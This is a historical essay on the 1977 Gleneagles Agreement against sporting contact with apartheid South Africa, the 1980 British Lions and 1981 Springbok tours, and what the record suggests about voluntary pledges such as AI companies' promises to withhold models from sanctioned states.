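# The Gleneagles Agreement and voluntary pledges to withhold AI from sanctioned states

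## What the Gleneagles Agreement said and why it was not binding

The Gleneagles Agreement is the usual name for a statement on sport and apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, that the leaders of the Commonwealth, an association of Britain and most of its former colonies, issued on 15 June 1977. The leaders undertook to discourage their citizens from playing sport with South Africa while apartheid lasted. They had agreed on the wording during a weekend retreat at Gleneagles, a golf resort in Scotland. Nobody signed the statement, and it had no legal force. The British Lions, a combined rugby team of British and Irish players, still toured South Africa in 1980, and the Springboks, South Africa's national rugby team, toured New Zealand in 1981.

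Some companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) have since pledged to keep their models from customers in particular states. Does the rugby record show that such voluntary pledges are unlikely to hold? If so, what binding rules could replace them? The parallel is obviously weak in one respect, because an AI company makes promises about its own conduct, while the governments at Gleneagles made promises about private rugby unions. The unions, which run the game in each country, had promised nothing.

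### Apartheid in sport and the 1976 tour

From 1948 until the early 1990s South Africa's governments ruled under apartheid, a system of laws that sorted people by race and reserved political power for white people. Sport was segregated too, with separate teams for players whom the state classed as white, black, Asian or "coloured" (mostly people of mixed descent). Officials talked more about reform in the 1970s, and the national rugby side held its first mixed trials in 1977, but little changed. Feather's *British Policy Towards Cultural Relations with South Africa, 1960 to 1994* (2020) reports that a politician of the ruling National Party admitted under questioning in parliament in October 1979 that integrated clubs and sports made up less than one per cent of the country's sporting activity. No black player appeared for the official Springbok team until 1981.

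Foreign tours mattered to the South African government because they suggested that the outside world would tolerate apartheid. By the mid-1970s there were fewer of them. The Olympic movement had shut South Africa out since 1964, according to its history page *Diplomatic Controversies*, and English cricket had broken off official tours, but rugby had not. New Zealand's All Blacks and South Africa's Springboks were the two strongest sides in the world, and supporters in both countries relished the contest.

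New Zealand's Labour prime minister, Norman Kirk, stopped a visit by South Africa's Springbok rugby team in 1973, partly to protect the 1974 Commonwealth Games in Christchurch. The decision was unpopular, especially in the countryside. Robert Muldoon, leader of New Zealand's National Party, promised to resume matches with South Africa and won the 1975 election. The All Blacks began their tour of South Africa on 30 June 1976, two weeks after the start of the Soweto uprising, in which hundreds died as the South African authorities put down protests. South African officials gave the team's Maori players "honorary white" status for the visit. According to NZHistory's *Gleneagles Agreement*, Muldoon held that a free and democratic country could not restrict its citizens' right to travel.

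The Montreal Olympics opened on 17 July. The Supreme Council for Sport in Africa, which coordinated sports policy among African states, wanted the International Olympic Committee to bar New Zealand. New Zealand's Olympic association replied that the rugby union's policies were beyond its control, and the international committee refused to act. Tanzania withdrew first, a week before the opening. By the count in the New Zealand Olympic Committee's *Olympic Summer Games*, 29 countries eventually stayed away, Iraq and Guyana among them, and a few teams left after they had already competed on the first day. (Counts vary: *Diplomatic Controversies* has 22 African countries and NZHistory's *The 1970s* has 26.)

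African governments had no power over the New Zealand rugby union, but they could damage an event that other people cared about. Doing so hurt runners and swimmers, including their own, who had nothing to do with rugby. This pressure was clumsy, but it produced the agreement.

### The bargain of June 1977

The next target was the 1978 Commonwealth Games in Edmonton, Canada. African states said they would boycott any event that included New Zealand while its rugby contacts with South Africa continued. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, raised the danger of a boycott with his British counterpart, James Callaghan, in March 1977, according to a newspaper report at the time, *Games boycott on summit agenda*.

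In March Muldoon said he believed there would be "no more significant contacts with racially selected teams", which left room for mixed teams. When the African states did not withdraw their threat, he went back to saying that New Zealand's teams would play whoever invited them. Callaghan told him that the choice was between a formula that everyone could accept before the June summit and a row that would probably wreck it. Australian officials sought an assurance that New Zealand would refuse visas to South African players, to be kept secret because New Zealand voters might object. Muldoon gave some ground in April, when a schoolboy rugby tour of South Africa was called off after advice from his deputy, Brian Talboys. But he would not accept a joint statement that described sporting contact as "offensive".

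The Commonwealth's secretary-general, Shridath Ramphal, settled on a declaration of principles that every leader could approve. His staff had been working on texts for some time. Kawamoto, in *Negotiating the Gleneagles Agreement (1977)*, found drafts of a declaration and a resolution by a staff member, Jeremy Pope, in files that the Secretariat opened in 2008. British officials thought the draft statement went well beyond their own policy, which was to oppose contact with segregated teams and reward sports that integrated. Its last paragraph looked forward to an end of contact for as long as apartheid lasted. The officials asked to change "apartheid" to "apartheid in sport", so that contact could resume in a sport that reformed, but they did not get the change.

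The leaders closed the deal in private talks at Gleneagles. In *Games ‘saved’*, a Reuters report of 15 June, Ali wrote that sources credited Muldoon, who had restated his government's total opposition to apartheid without adding, as he usually did, that it would not condemn sportsmen who played South Africans. Ali also cited a warning by the *Guardian*'s diplomatic correspondent that African enthusiasm was already fading and that New Zealand and others could use loopholes in the text.

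### What the leaders promised

The central sentence, as reproduced in the Institute of Commonwealth Studies' *Key Commonwealth Documents*, starts strongly and then weakens. The leaders accepted an "urgent duty" on each government "vigorously to combat the evil of apartheid" by withholding support for sporting contact and by taking "every practical step to discourage" it. Discouragement is compatible with the contact going ahead. A government that wrote a stern letter to its rugby union had discouraged a tour, even if the team then went. "Every practical step" raises the standard, but only if somebody decides which steps are practical. The next paragraph leaves that decision to each government, which was to choose its methods "in accordance with its law", and the leaders did not undertake to change any law.

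The Commonwealth's *From the Archive* (2016) nonetheless describes an "effective boycott" that committed members to stop taking part in competitions with South Africans, which is much more than the leaders wrote. Callaghan's own explanation, printed on the same page, was that they had agreed to use their "best efforts".

The leaders conceded that success would need the "active participation" of their citizens and national sporting organisations, and they issued a "collective call" for it. Governments had made the promise to one another, but it concerned the conduct of unions and players who had not taken part in the talks. A union that had promised nothing could therefore send a team, and its government could still have kept its word.

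In the other passage, the leaders welcomed "the belief, unanimously expressed", that future sporting contacts "of any significance" were unlikely while apartheid lasted. This is a prediction and commits nobody to anything, although it sounds like an assurance and African leaders had reason to take it as one. It is also close to the forecast Muldoon had made in March. The 1980 and 1981 tours would test the prediction.

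The leaders named no body to monitor compliance and set no penalty for a breach. The closest they came was to say that fulfilling the commitments was "essential to the harmonious development of Commonwealth sport". After the boycott of the 1976 Montreal Olympics, everyone present would have understood this as a warning of further boycotts.

Britain's handling of the agreement in the following weeks shows how much discretion the text left. In July 1977 the foreign secretary, David Owen, set out five options for Callaghan. They included changing immigration policy so that the government could exclude South African players, and cutting public sports funding from any organisation that kept up contact. Owen thought the funding cut would work but called it "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and wanted it in reserve. On immigration he asked only for contingency plans. He recommended writing to the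 sports councils at once. Officials also decided not to reveal how they interpreted the agreement, which left them free to decide later how to apply it. John Leahy, an official who had helped draft it, later called it "a fudge". Feather nevertheless regards it as a watershed, because Britain gave up its practice of favouring contact with sports that had made some progress. That seems right about policy, but the agreement gave the government no new power over a rugby union.

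### Where binding force comes from

A rule is binding if breaking it carries a legal penalty or if a court or authority can stop the breach. A non-binding commitment is a public promise that no court or authority can enforce as law, however strongly it is worded.

Whether an agreement between states is binding depends on what the participants intended. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on clarifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to determine this. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the chair of the commission's drafting committee, explains the method. If the participants have stated whether they mean to be bound, that normally settles the matter. Otherwise, one weighs all the evidence, including the circumstances in which they adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards.

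The Gleneagles leaders included no such statement, so the agreement's legal status has to be inferred from other evidence. The words "duty" and "commitments" suggest an obligation, but most of the other evidence suggests otherwise. The text has no provision for ratification or for settling disputes. Callaghan told the House of Commons the next day that a "statement" had followed "informal discussion" (Hansard, *House of Commons Statement*). Six years later a British minister, Neil Macfarlane, told MPs that the drafters had used "broad principles" so that governments could have discretion under their own laws (Hansard, 1983). Feather calls the agreement "deliberately vague, not legally binding", which is hard to dispute.

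Binding force could have come from several places, and each reaches different people.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and it usually affects private people only once a state has acted on it at home. Gleneagles was not a treaty, but the sports boycott eventually got one. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against apartheid in sports in December 1977 and, according to United Nations records, asked a committee to draft a convention. The drafting took until 1985 and produced the United Nations' *International Convention Against Apartheid in Sports*.

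| | Gleneagles, 1977 | UN convention, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on governments | "Discourage" contact | "Not permit" contact |
| Methods | Each government's choice | Several prescribed, including refusal of funds |
| Consequences for players and unions | None | Loss of funding, honours and access to national facilities |
| South African teams at the border | Not mentioned | Refusal of visas or entry |
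| Monitoring | None | A 15-member commission and reports every two years |

Even the convention was hard to enforce. One state could complain to the commission about another only if both had agreed to the procedure, and a dispute could reach the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The larger problem was membership. The convention came into force in April 1988, and the United Nations now lists 62 parties, including Benin, which ratified in 2017, long after apartheid ended. Jamaica, Nigeria and Tanzania joined, but Britain, New Zealand, Australia and Canada did not, so the strict rule bound governments that already wanted the boycott but not those whose teams South Africa most wanted to play.

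Under domestic law, a state can act directly against people and companies by refusing a visa, imposing a fine or prosecuting someone who breaks an order, if the legislature has given it the power. British ministers had looked into excluding a South African cricket team in 1970 and found no legal grounds, which is why Owen's list began with immigration policy.

A contract binds whoever agreed to it, and the other side can sue if it is broken. A sports council that made its grants conditional on staying away from South Africa could have enforced that condition against any union that took the money, but not against a union that could fund itself.

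An organisation's constitution binds its members for as long as they want to belong, which is how South Africa was kept out of the Olympics. It does not bind non-members, as New Zealand's Olympic association pointed out in 1976 when it said it had no control over rugby.

A company's public pledge about its own customers fits none of these. It is not an agreement between states, and the International Law Commission has left private entities out of its project. A court could enforce the pledge only if a statute or contract backed it.

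### Pressure, denial and the record of each case

The harm done by a broken promise depends partly on what the promise was for. A sport sanction is the refusal of sporting contact with a country in order to change its policy. It is a pressure sanction, meant to work through the discomfort or shame it causes. Its target population is the people in the sanctioned country whose discontent might sway their government. In South Africa these were chiefly white rugby and cricket followers. In 1974 Norman West, a coloured journalist, was among those who told British diplomats that sport was where outsiders could put the most pressure on whites.

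A denial sanction is meant to keep a capability out of the target's hands. Britain's arms embargo on South Africa was one, and it could work without making white South Africans feel ashamed, so long as the weapons did not arrive. A single tour that breaks a sporting boycott ends the isolation for a season and gives the government a propaganda success, but other countries' refusals may still hurt. With an arms embargo, one willing supplier can be enough to defeat everyone else's restraint. A refusal to supply AI could be either kind of sanction, and the effect of a leak would depend on which kind it was.

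Cases as different as a rugby tour and a software contract can be compared by recording the same four facts for each: who promised, who could break the promise, what the consequences of a breach were, and what happened. The consequences need the most care, because they often fall on someone other than whoever broke the promise. The Gleneagles Agreement set no penalty for a breach. The real pressure came from the threat to the 1978 Edmonton Games, and the harm would have fallen on Canada, as host, and on athletes in other sports. That threat was enough to bring Muldoon to an agreement, and the Games went ahead with only Nigeria staying away in protest. The rugby unions could break the boycott whenever they accepted an invitation, and they had no team at Edmonton to lose.

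## The British Lions in South Africa, 1980

The tours committee of the Home Unions, the rugby unions of England, Scotland, Wales and Ireland, decided whether the British Lions would tour South Africa in 1980. Each union supplied two of the committee's eight members, according to *British Lions must decide whether they dare go into the political rugby den*, an August 1979 column by Alan Watkins of the London *Observer*, available on Papers Past. The committee had to deal with two governments because the Irish union ran the game on both sides of the border. Only the British government had made a promise at Gleneagles, because the Republic of Ireland had left the Commonwealth in 1949.

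British clubs kept visiting South Africa after 1977. In March 1979 a minister told MPs that three English and three Welsh clubs were planning summer tours at their hosts' expense, according to Hansard. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government took office that May and accepted the agreement it had inherited. In June a Labour peer, Lord Goronwy-Roberts, said that successive governments had "no actual power to prohibit these visits" and could only try persuasion. Hansard shows that Lord Carrington, the new foreign secretary, agreed.

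### The Barbarians in Britain, 1979

The Home Unions had invited the South African Barbarians, a separate team from the better-known British Barbarians, to tour in the autumn of 1979. The squad had eight white, eight coloured and eight black players, and its manager called it multi-racial. Davis accepted that description in *The S.A. Barbarians Rugby Tour to Britain* but pointed out that every player came from a club under the official South African Rugby Board. The rival South African Rugby Union, which wanted rugby without racial divisions at any level, had no players in the squad.

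Hector Monro, the British sports minister, wrote to the unions on 1 September and asked them to reconsider. The reply a day later was that the committee "stands by its invitation". Both letters appear in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Sport (Sporting relations with South Africa)* (2010), a catalogue of papers from the prime minister's office. Thatcher discussed the tour with six ministers on 4 September, and on 14 September the government issued a press statement opposing tours to and from South Africa. Monro kept referring the unions to that statement for months.

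The Sports Council, the public body that funded sport, called on the unions to cancel the tour, as did the Labour and Liberal parties and the British Council of Churches, according to the archive entry for Stop All Racist Tours' *Stop the Barbarians* (1979). The Barbarians came anyway and played minor British sides. According to Hansard, West Midlands police sent 76 officers of their special patrol group to the match at Coventry. Somebody put nails on a Welsh pitch. When Jamaica's prime minister, Michael Manley, complained, Thatcher (1979) replied that the government was not supporting the tour, but that the sporting bodies "are not under Government control".

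The Irish government also asked its union to withdraw the invitation, and the union refused. Dublin then barred the team from the country. Officials drafted an order under the Aliens Act that named the Barbarians and forbade them to land, as The Irish Times' *Ban on South African rugby team entering State drawn up* reports from the attorney general's files. The order could not have stopped players who came in through Britain or Northern Ireland, and the government would not tell the union which power it was using. The team still did not play in the Republic. The ban removed two of the eight originally scheduled matches, according to Brooks in *McBride back's Barbarian rugby tour*. France had recently stopped a South African tour in a similar way, by indicating that it would withhold visas.

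### How the unions decided

In late November 1979 the Home Unions put off a decision on the Lions, explaining that the South African board had not yet sent a formal invitation, although the tour was already on the British rugby calendar, according to The Press' *S.A. tour plans hang in balance* (1979). British sports officials were worried that African states might threaten to boycott the Moscow Olympics the next summer unless the organisers excluded Britain, as they had tried to have New Zealand excluded from Montreal. A vice-president of the Moscow organising committee had also said that a British team would be unwelcome if the Lions toured.

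Both threats soon weakened. A foreign office minister later told MPs that the Supreme Council for Sport in Africa had announced in December that its members did not plan to boycott Moscow over the Lions (Hansard). Then Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the British government began to want its own athletes to stay away from Moscow. The 1982 Commonwealth Games in Brisbane were still at risk, as the Australians pointed out, but they were more than two years away. The kind of pressure that had brought Muldoon to an agreement in 1977 was therefore weak when the committee made its decision.

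On 3 January 1980 Monro wrote to the committee's chairman, urging him to decide against the tour, and published the letter. (Monro gave this date in Hansard, but a minister in the Lords later dated the letter 7 January.) Within days the committee met in London and confirmed that the Lions would go (The Press, *Lions tour 'on'*, 1980). On 17 January Thatcher told the Commons that the tour was contrary to the Gleneagles Agreement (Hansard).

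### What ministers did and what they left alone

The government asked the Lions to stay at home several times before they left. Beyond that it used three measures, all of them mild.

In March 1980 Earl Ferrers, a minister, told the Lords that civil servants and members of the armed forces who joined the tour would not get paid leave and would have to use their annual leave. He added that the selectors had picked none so far, which meant the rule had little practical effect at that point. "I suppose it can be said that the Government have not succeeded either," he conceded, in Hansard. Labour-controlled Wigan Council went much further, telling the England winger John Carleton that he would lose his teaching job if he toured. He went, lost the job, and found work with a building society. "It was not a difficult decision," he said in The Independent's *Where are they now?*.

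The British government also withheld embassy co-operation, apart from the consular help available to any British traveller. Diplomats in South Africa then asked London how many of them could watch a match together without appearing to give official approval. London eventually told them that none could, according to The National Archives' account of Foreign Office files.

As its third measure, the government instructed the Sports Council not to sponsor any event in South Africa or any match against an official South African team. This kept public funds out of the tour but did not affect the unions' ordinary grants. Abraham Ordia, who headed the Supreme Council for Sport in Africa, urged Britain to cut those grants. Ministers had known of the option since 28 September 1979, when Monro's department wrote to Downing Street about it. It is not clear why they did not use it. David Owen's 1977 view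 that such a cut was a sledgehammer may still have prevailed. It was also doubtful that a cut would have had much effect, since Watkins described the Rugby Football Union, the English body, as completely independent of both the Sports Council and the Olympic authorities.

Only taking away the players' passports would certainly have kept them at home. On 26 March the Foreign Office told Britain's high commissioner in Lagos that this "would theoretically be possible". But governments had used the power fewer than a dozen times since the war, always in direct support of the national interest, and ministers did not regard it as a real option.

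### The tour

The Lions went to South Africa in May. That month, police in Cape Town shot two children during a school students' protest, and the first Test took place in the same city. *A tour that divided world rugby* (BusinessLIVE, 2020) describes the Lions as the first team of international repute to play the Springboks in four years. They lost the opening Test 26–22 and the series 3–1, but won all 14 of their other matches, according to the British & Irish Lions' *Classic Match*.

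In late June Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, asked the government to urge the unions to bring the team home because of the violence. Lord Mowbray replied for the government that the tour was three-quarters over and another appeal would serve no purpose (Hansard). Thatcher confirmed in July that she had sent no appeals after the team left.

Some players later changed their minds. John Robbie, who joined the squad as a replacement, still calls it a highlight of his rugby career but believes it was wrong to go. Tony Ward, who scored 18 points in the first Test, was so appalled by what he saw that he refused to return with Ireland a year later. The captain, Bill Beaumont, supported a Springbok tour of Britain when he returned, according to Papers Past's *Beaumont backs tour*.

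### The unions' case

The Irish union made the bluntest case for playing. "The IRFU knows no politics," its president, Robert Ganly, wrote in 1981, and he argued that playing a country did not imply accepting its political system. The union objected to becoming "an unwilling weapon of political protest", which it thought was no business of an amateur sporting body. It also stressed its long friendship with the South African board. The historian O'Callaghan reports these statements in *During apartheid, the IRFU made the extraordinary decision to tour South Africa* and judges that the union put loyalty to fellow administrators above its own government's wishes.

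Others claimed contact did good. Willie John McBride, the Irishman who captained the 1974 Lions in South Africa, thought the white administrators had "tried hard to develop rugby among the blacks and the Coloureds" and that visitors should encourage them. Ganly's colleague Jimmy Montgomery said the Barbarians' visit would promote racial harmony. Several Conservative MPs agreed, and one asked how Monro could object to rugby in South Africa while athletes prepared for the Moscow Olympics.

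The argument from contact had some basis, since the Barbarians' mixed squad would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. But the reform it relied on had stalled at government level. According to Davis, the official board and the non-racial union signed a declaration in July 1977 in favour of non-racial rugby at all levels, and the South African sports minister refused to accept it. Players who were not white still needed permits to use "white" grounds. The Sports Council sent investigators to South Africa early in 1980. When an MP suggested that their report justified supporting the tour, Monro replied that it only confirmed the government's assessment (Hansard).

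### Ireland's attempt

The Irish government had shown in 1979 that it would shut out a South African team, but it could do less about Irish players who wanted to tour South Africa. On 25 March 1980 Brian Lenihan, the foreign minister, told the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, that the government opposed the tour and that its departments would refuse special leave, though state-sponsored companies could make their own decisions. When a deputy suggested withdrawing tax concessions on match tickets, Lenihan replied that there were areas into which it was "not practicable to go". He also said that he could not stop a citizen travelling on an Irish passport, and would not belong to a government that could (Oireachtas, *Lions' African Tour*, 1980).

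Irish officials privately considered having the army refuse leave to Ciarán Fitzgerald, an officer and Ireland international who would have needed nearly three months off, according to state papers reported by The42, an Irish sports site. The Lions did not pick him, so the plan was not tested until Ireland's own tour the following year.

In May 1981 the prime minister, Charles Haughey, summoned the union's officials and told them to cancel that tour, but they went ahead. This time the refusal of leave kept Fitzgerald and Paul McNaughton at home, while Robbie and two others resigned from their jobs to play. Three more players, including Ward, declined on principle. African countries had meanwhile retaliated against other Irish sport. An Ethiopian team withdrew from a cross-country race in Cork, and Zimbabwe refused entry to a touring club from Greystones.

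### The same line on Moscow

In March 1980, Thatcher was asked whether she would treat the Lions as she was treating Olympic athletes. She answered that the government was "taking the same line" on both and had tried to "advise and persuade" their governing bodies to refuse to take part (Hansard).

She was right about the measures. The government refused paid special leave for Moscow but allowed annual and unpaid leave. It withdrew the embassy officer who served as the British team's Olympic attaché and kept only the ordinary consular help. The Sports Council could fund neither event. No law stopped athletes from going. Norman St John-Stevas, the leader of the Commons, said before the House debated the Games that only an Act of Parliament could create a legal obligation (Hansard).

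The government put much more effort into opposing British participation in the Moscow Olympics. Ministers lobbied to move the Games to another city, and Thatcher told Sir Denis Follows, chairman of the British Olympic Association, that British athletes who took part would "seem to condone an international crime", a phrase reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. She wrote nothing comparable about rugby. When Lord Hatch complained of the difference in publicity, Lord Mowbray replied that Britain was acting with its allies, that the Games covered several sports and that they formed one part of a wider response to the invasion. His description was fair, but he was also conceding that the government had made much less effort over South Africa.

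The greater effort had the same result, and the British Olympic Association sent a team to the Moscow Olympics. Ireland's government withdrew an £8,000 grant from its Olympic council and corporate sponsors then pulled out, but emergency money from the International Olympic Committee allowed the Irish team to go. Of the nine countries in the European Economic Community, only West Germany stayed away.

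### Lack of power or lack of will

British ministers usually said that they lacked the legal power to stop the Lions tour. When Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal, asked Thatcher to intervene, Thatcher (1980) replied that governing bodies were "rightly autonomous" and that ministers had no power to direct their day-to-day affairs. Her account of the law was accurate, but "rightly" suggests that she would not have wanted the power even if Parliament had offered it. The Foreign Office knew that it could remove passports, and the government did not ask Parliament for a milder power.

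The government chose not to stop the tour. Sympathy with South African rugby does not seem to have been the main reason. If it had been, one would expect Thatcher to have taken harsher measures over the Moscow Olympics, since she was undoubtedly hostile to the host, but there too she only gave advice. Lenihan, whose government had made no Gleneagles pledge, also went no further than advice. Watkins opposed playing in South Africa but likewise did not think a government should prevent it. All of them treated a citizen's freedom to travel as worth more than a successful boycott.

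The government probably could not have stopped the tour even if it had used every measure short of withholding passports or passing a new law. Carleton and the Irish tourists of 1981 gave up their jobs to tour, and Ireland competed at the Moscow Olympics despite losing a grant. Cutting the unions' domestic grants was never tried, and it might have mattered more to the smaller unions than to England's.

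A tour by a South African team was easier to stop. Ireland kept the South African Barbarians out within weeks by closing its border to them. British ministers had less excuse for not stopping such a tour, because Owen's options in 1977 had included a power to exclude South African players. That power could not have stopped the Lions, who needed permission to enter South Africa and were welcome there.

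## The Springboks in New Zealand, 1981

In 1981, the government of New Zealand's prime minister, Robert Muldoon, could legally refuse the Springboks the visas they needed to enter the country. British ministers had lacked that option with the Lions, who were travelling to South Africa. Muldoon's government repeatedly said it opposed the Springbok tour, but it issued the visas.

### The invitation and the letters

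In June 1977 Muldoon promised to go on persuading sporting bodies to give up South African contacts, and said he did not think New Zealand would "ever play a racially selected South African team again". Ramphal quoted the remark against him in *P.M. let the side down*, an August 1981 article for the London *Times*. But Muldoon's government had always qualified its position. Two months after Gleneagles, Brian Talboys, the deputy prime minister, told Parliament that players invited to South Africa would not have government support but were free to go. The National Party's 1978 election policy also left sports bodies to choose their own opponents. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand Rugby Football Union took this stance as permission to go ahead.

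By April 1980 a Springbok tour was a real possibility, and Talboys, who was also foreign minister, wrote to the union's chairman, Ces Blazey. In the letter, printed in full in Papers Past's *Mr Talboys urges rugby union to consider S.A. tour carefully* (1980), he said he was "deeply concerned" that a tour was even an option. He asked the union's council to take account of the "grave responsibilities it has under the Gleneagles Agreement", although the agreement was between governments and gave the union no responsibilities. Talboys also restated the policy that sporting bodies, not the government, should make these decisions. Blazey could reasonably conclude that the government would be unhappy about a tour but would allow it.

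The union invited the South Africans on 12 September 1980. Blazey called the tour "purely a sporting matter" and said that South African rugby was breaking down racial barriers, with mixed trials and five non-white selectors out of seven, according to Reid (2021) in the *New Zealand Herald*. Talboys said he was disappointed and again ruled out stopping the tour. The Commonwealth Secretariat accused the government of making only a "ritual bow" towards opposition. In October, Talboys told Ramphal that the phrase had made his task harder and that he believed the union would reconsider, according to *Govt's stand on tour defended* (1980) in The Press. In December the union confirmed a schedule of 16 matches.

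Muldoon went further in March 1981, when he said publicly that he thought the tour should not take place. His government also turned down the union's request for $10,000 towards coaching.

In May Blazey released a reply to Talboys before Talboys had received it. He wrote that the other rugby countries had gone on playing South Africa unless their governments had "made it impossible" (Papers Past, *Defiant tour stand by Rugby Union*). He had also told Talboys that the union had neither the knowledge nor the desire to make political decisions, which were a matter for the government. David Lange, a later Labour prime minister, reminded Blazey of this (Papers Past, *Mr Lange's letter to Rugby Union*). The government held that the decision belonged to the union because it was about sport, while the union held that any political objection was the government's business, so neither would take responsibility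 for keeping the Gleneagles promise.

In June Parliament asked the union to "reconsider" the invitation, after the National Party declined to support a stronger wording that asked the union to "withdraw" it. Muldoon made a last appeal to the union on television and radio, saying, "Think well before you make your decision." The union met on 10 July and let the invitation stand.

### The visas

The South African squad applied for visas on 1 July. New Zealand had no mission in South Africa, so the British consulate-general in Johannesburg issued the visas on 13 July on New Zealand's authority, as Lord Carrington told the House of Lords (Hansard).

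Aussie Malcolm, a National MP, confirmed that the government could lawfully have refused the Springboks entry. In a report on Papers Past, he said the government's policy was not to deny entry to sports and cultural groups just because it disliked their politics. New Zealand had not followed that policy consistently. The London *Sunday Times* pointed out that it had refused visas to sportsmen from Russia, Rhodesia and Taiwan, according to *R.U. 'not asked to call off tour'* on Papers Past.

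In November 1980 the Supreme Council for Sport in Africa had argued that although New Zealand had always said it could not stop its players going abroad, "it is not sportsmen who control visas". The council asked why New Zealand could not refuse visas if Australia and Canada could. Talboys replied that since Gleneagles no New Zealand national team had played in South Africa and no team claiming to represent South Africa had come to New Zealand, all without compulsion. "Has any country, using compulsion, done better?" he asked (*Mr Talboys to plead again with Rugby Union to stop tour*, Papers Past). This was a good defence of the previous three years, but the union had already invited the Springboks.

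### Muldoon's reading and the case against it

Muldoon held that a free country may discourage its citizens but must not coerce them. He said in The Press' *Sir Shridath's allegiance 'with new Commonwealth'* (1981) that the obligation "was to discourage sporting contacts and not to prohibit them", and that New Zealand had therefore not breached it. He said he had made this clear during the drafting and ever since. He valued the freedom of sportsmen as highly as that of the press, he said in The Press' *PM talks on tour freedom* (1981).

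Muldoon had some support abroad. A British Foreign Office paper of July 1981, reproduced in HKinTexts' *Background Note*, records Australia's belief that New Zealand had chosen a "different and unique" interpretation, but calls this incorrect because Britain interpreted the agreement the same way. Britain was hardly neutral, though, since it had let in the South African Barbarians in 1979. Muldoon also claimed that Malcolm Fraser, Australia's prime minister, agreed with him, but Fraser contradicted him. "We withhold visas from people representing South Africa as a team: not from individuals," Fraser said in The Press' *Fraser view of accord* (1981).

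Muldoon's critics disagreed about what the agreement required. The Supreme Council said that admitting the Springboks would violate it. Ramphal, who saw the question as "one of performance", conceded that nobody was obliged to use immigration powers, but argued that a government that gave up its strongest means had a duty to work harder with the others.

Muldoon was right that the agreement did not oblige him to refuse visas, since the leaders had promised only to "discourage" contact and had left the methods to each government. His argument from freedom was weaker. The text allows for each country's law, but the obstacle in New Zealand was a policy the government had chosen. Refusing visas would have deprived New Zealand's players of one opponent, but it would not have restricted any New Zealander's right to travel, which was the freedom Muldoon had invoked over the 1976 tour.

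Ramphal's reading fits the text better because it accounts for the words "every practical step". On 29 July the acting prime minister, Duncan MacIntyre, had listed the government's efforts for Parliament, including four letters that expressed "concern" and asked the union "to reconsider", "to think again" and "to weigh the consequences". According to the *Sunday Times*, no minister had ever specifically asked the union to call off the tour, as Norman Kirk had in 1973. Blazey told the newspaper that the union could have been obliged to comply with such a request. It suited him to share the blame for a disastrous tour, and the British unions had ignored plain requests of this kind. Still, the government could have made a direct request without spending money or coercing anyone. Since it did not, it is hard to accept that it took every practical step.

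Talboys claimed to have done everything "short of coercion", but the government had gone further a year earlier to keep athletes away from the Moscow Olympics. In Papers Past's *'Disgusting' TV tour coverage*, a Labour MP, T. K. Burke, said New Zealand's Olympic association had voted 12 to 4 to send a team. MacIntyre then visited its members late at night, and they voted again, by 6 to 5 as Burke remembered it, to stay at home. Muldoon boasted that New Zealand had largely succeeded over Moscow where Britain and Australia had failed.

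### The electoral incentive

Muldoon had political reasons to keep the pressure on the union mild. New Zealanders were divided over the tour, and opinion shifted. An early *Herald* survey found only 34 per cent against it. A Heylen poll published four days after the invitation found that support had fallen from 57 to 30 per cent, with 46 per cent opposed. In a *Herald* poll in late July 1981, as the tour began, 42 per cent said a Springbok team should have come and 49 per cent said it should not have.

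Where the tour's supporters lived mattered more electorally than the national majority against it. New Zealand elected its MPs by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each electorate wins. NZHistory's *Opinion around New Zealand on the 1981 Springbok tour* shows majorities against the tour in the four main cities and strong support in provincial centres such as Hamilton, Timaru and Invercargill. New Plymouth favoured the tour by 51 per cent to 40. Provincial New Zealand had six crucial marginal seats.

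In the election of 28 November 1981, National won 47 of the 92 seats, Labour 43 and the small Social Credit party two, although Labour received more votes than National. On election night National had only 46 seats, which would have given Social Credit the balance of power. Three days later, the count in Gisborne gave National that rural seat by four votes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Muldoon squeaks by in New Zealand election* (1981). In the newspaper's view, the tour had won National several marginal seats and lost it votes in Wellington Central.

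The political scientist Alan McRobie found that fewer than 1 per cent of electors based their vote on the tour, in equal proportions for both parties, but he called the tour "almost certainly decisive" for National. Barry Gustafson, who reviewed *From Muldoon to Lange* in *New Zealand Books*, thought these claims contradictory. They are compatible if the tour gained National a few votes in provincial marginals and lost it a similar number in cities, where they mattered less. However, National's majority was so small that almost any issue could be called decisive.

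It is harder to say whether Muldoon allowed the tour in order to win the election. He said in March that it was more likely to hurt the government's chances than help them, and he had held the same position since 1977, when no election was near. But he had won in 1975 after promising to resume matches with South Africa. Refusing the visas would have gone against the voters who had responded to that promise, in an election year with inflation above 15 per cent. That probably explains why he did not change his mind even when he thought the tour was a mistake.

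### Fifty-six days

The Springboks landed at Auckland on 19 July and beat Poverty Bay in Gisborne three days later. On 25 July, before their match against Waikato in Hamilton, several hundred protesters tore down a fence and occupied the pitch. Police arrested about 50 of them but feared they could not control the angry crowd. They called off the match when they also heard that a light plane was heading for the ground and that its pilot had threatened to crash into the grandstand. Rugby supporters then attacked protesters around the city. Nelson Mandela, in prison on Robben Island, heard that the protesters had stopped the game and later said it was as "if the sun had come out", according to NZHistory's *A taste of things to come?*.

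The government promised the police help from the army. On 29 July police and marchers clashed in Molesworth Street, near Parliament in Wellington, and scores of protesters were hurt. In August a suspected arson fire destroyed a grandstand at Christchurch's Rugby Park, and the authorities cancelled the match at Timaru for fear of more violence. A light plane dropped flour bombs on the players during the final Test in Auckland, which the All Blacks won 25–22 to take the series 2–1.

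More than 150,000 people took part in over 200 demonstrations, and police charged 1,500 people with offences, according to NZHistory's *1981 Springbok tour*. The police had planned to use 3,600 officers, about 73 per cent of the force. At the end of 1980 Muldoon had estimated that policing would cost up to $2.7 million, but the eventual estimate was $15 million. The public made 362 complaints against the police, six of which led to charges. The protesters had no legal power, but they got two of the 16 matches cancelled.

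### What the tour cost abroad

Australia refused the team transit visas, and the team's aircraft could not refuel there. The Springboks travelled through the United States instead, which lengthened the journey but did not endanger the tour. Carrington told the Lords that Britain would not advise Hong Kong, then a British colony, to follow Australia's example.

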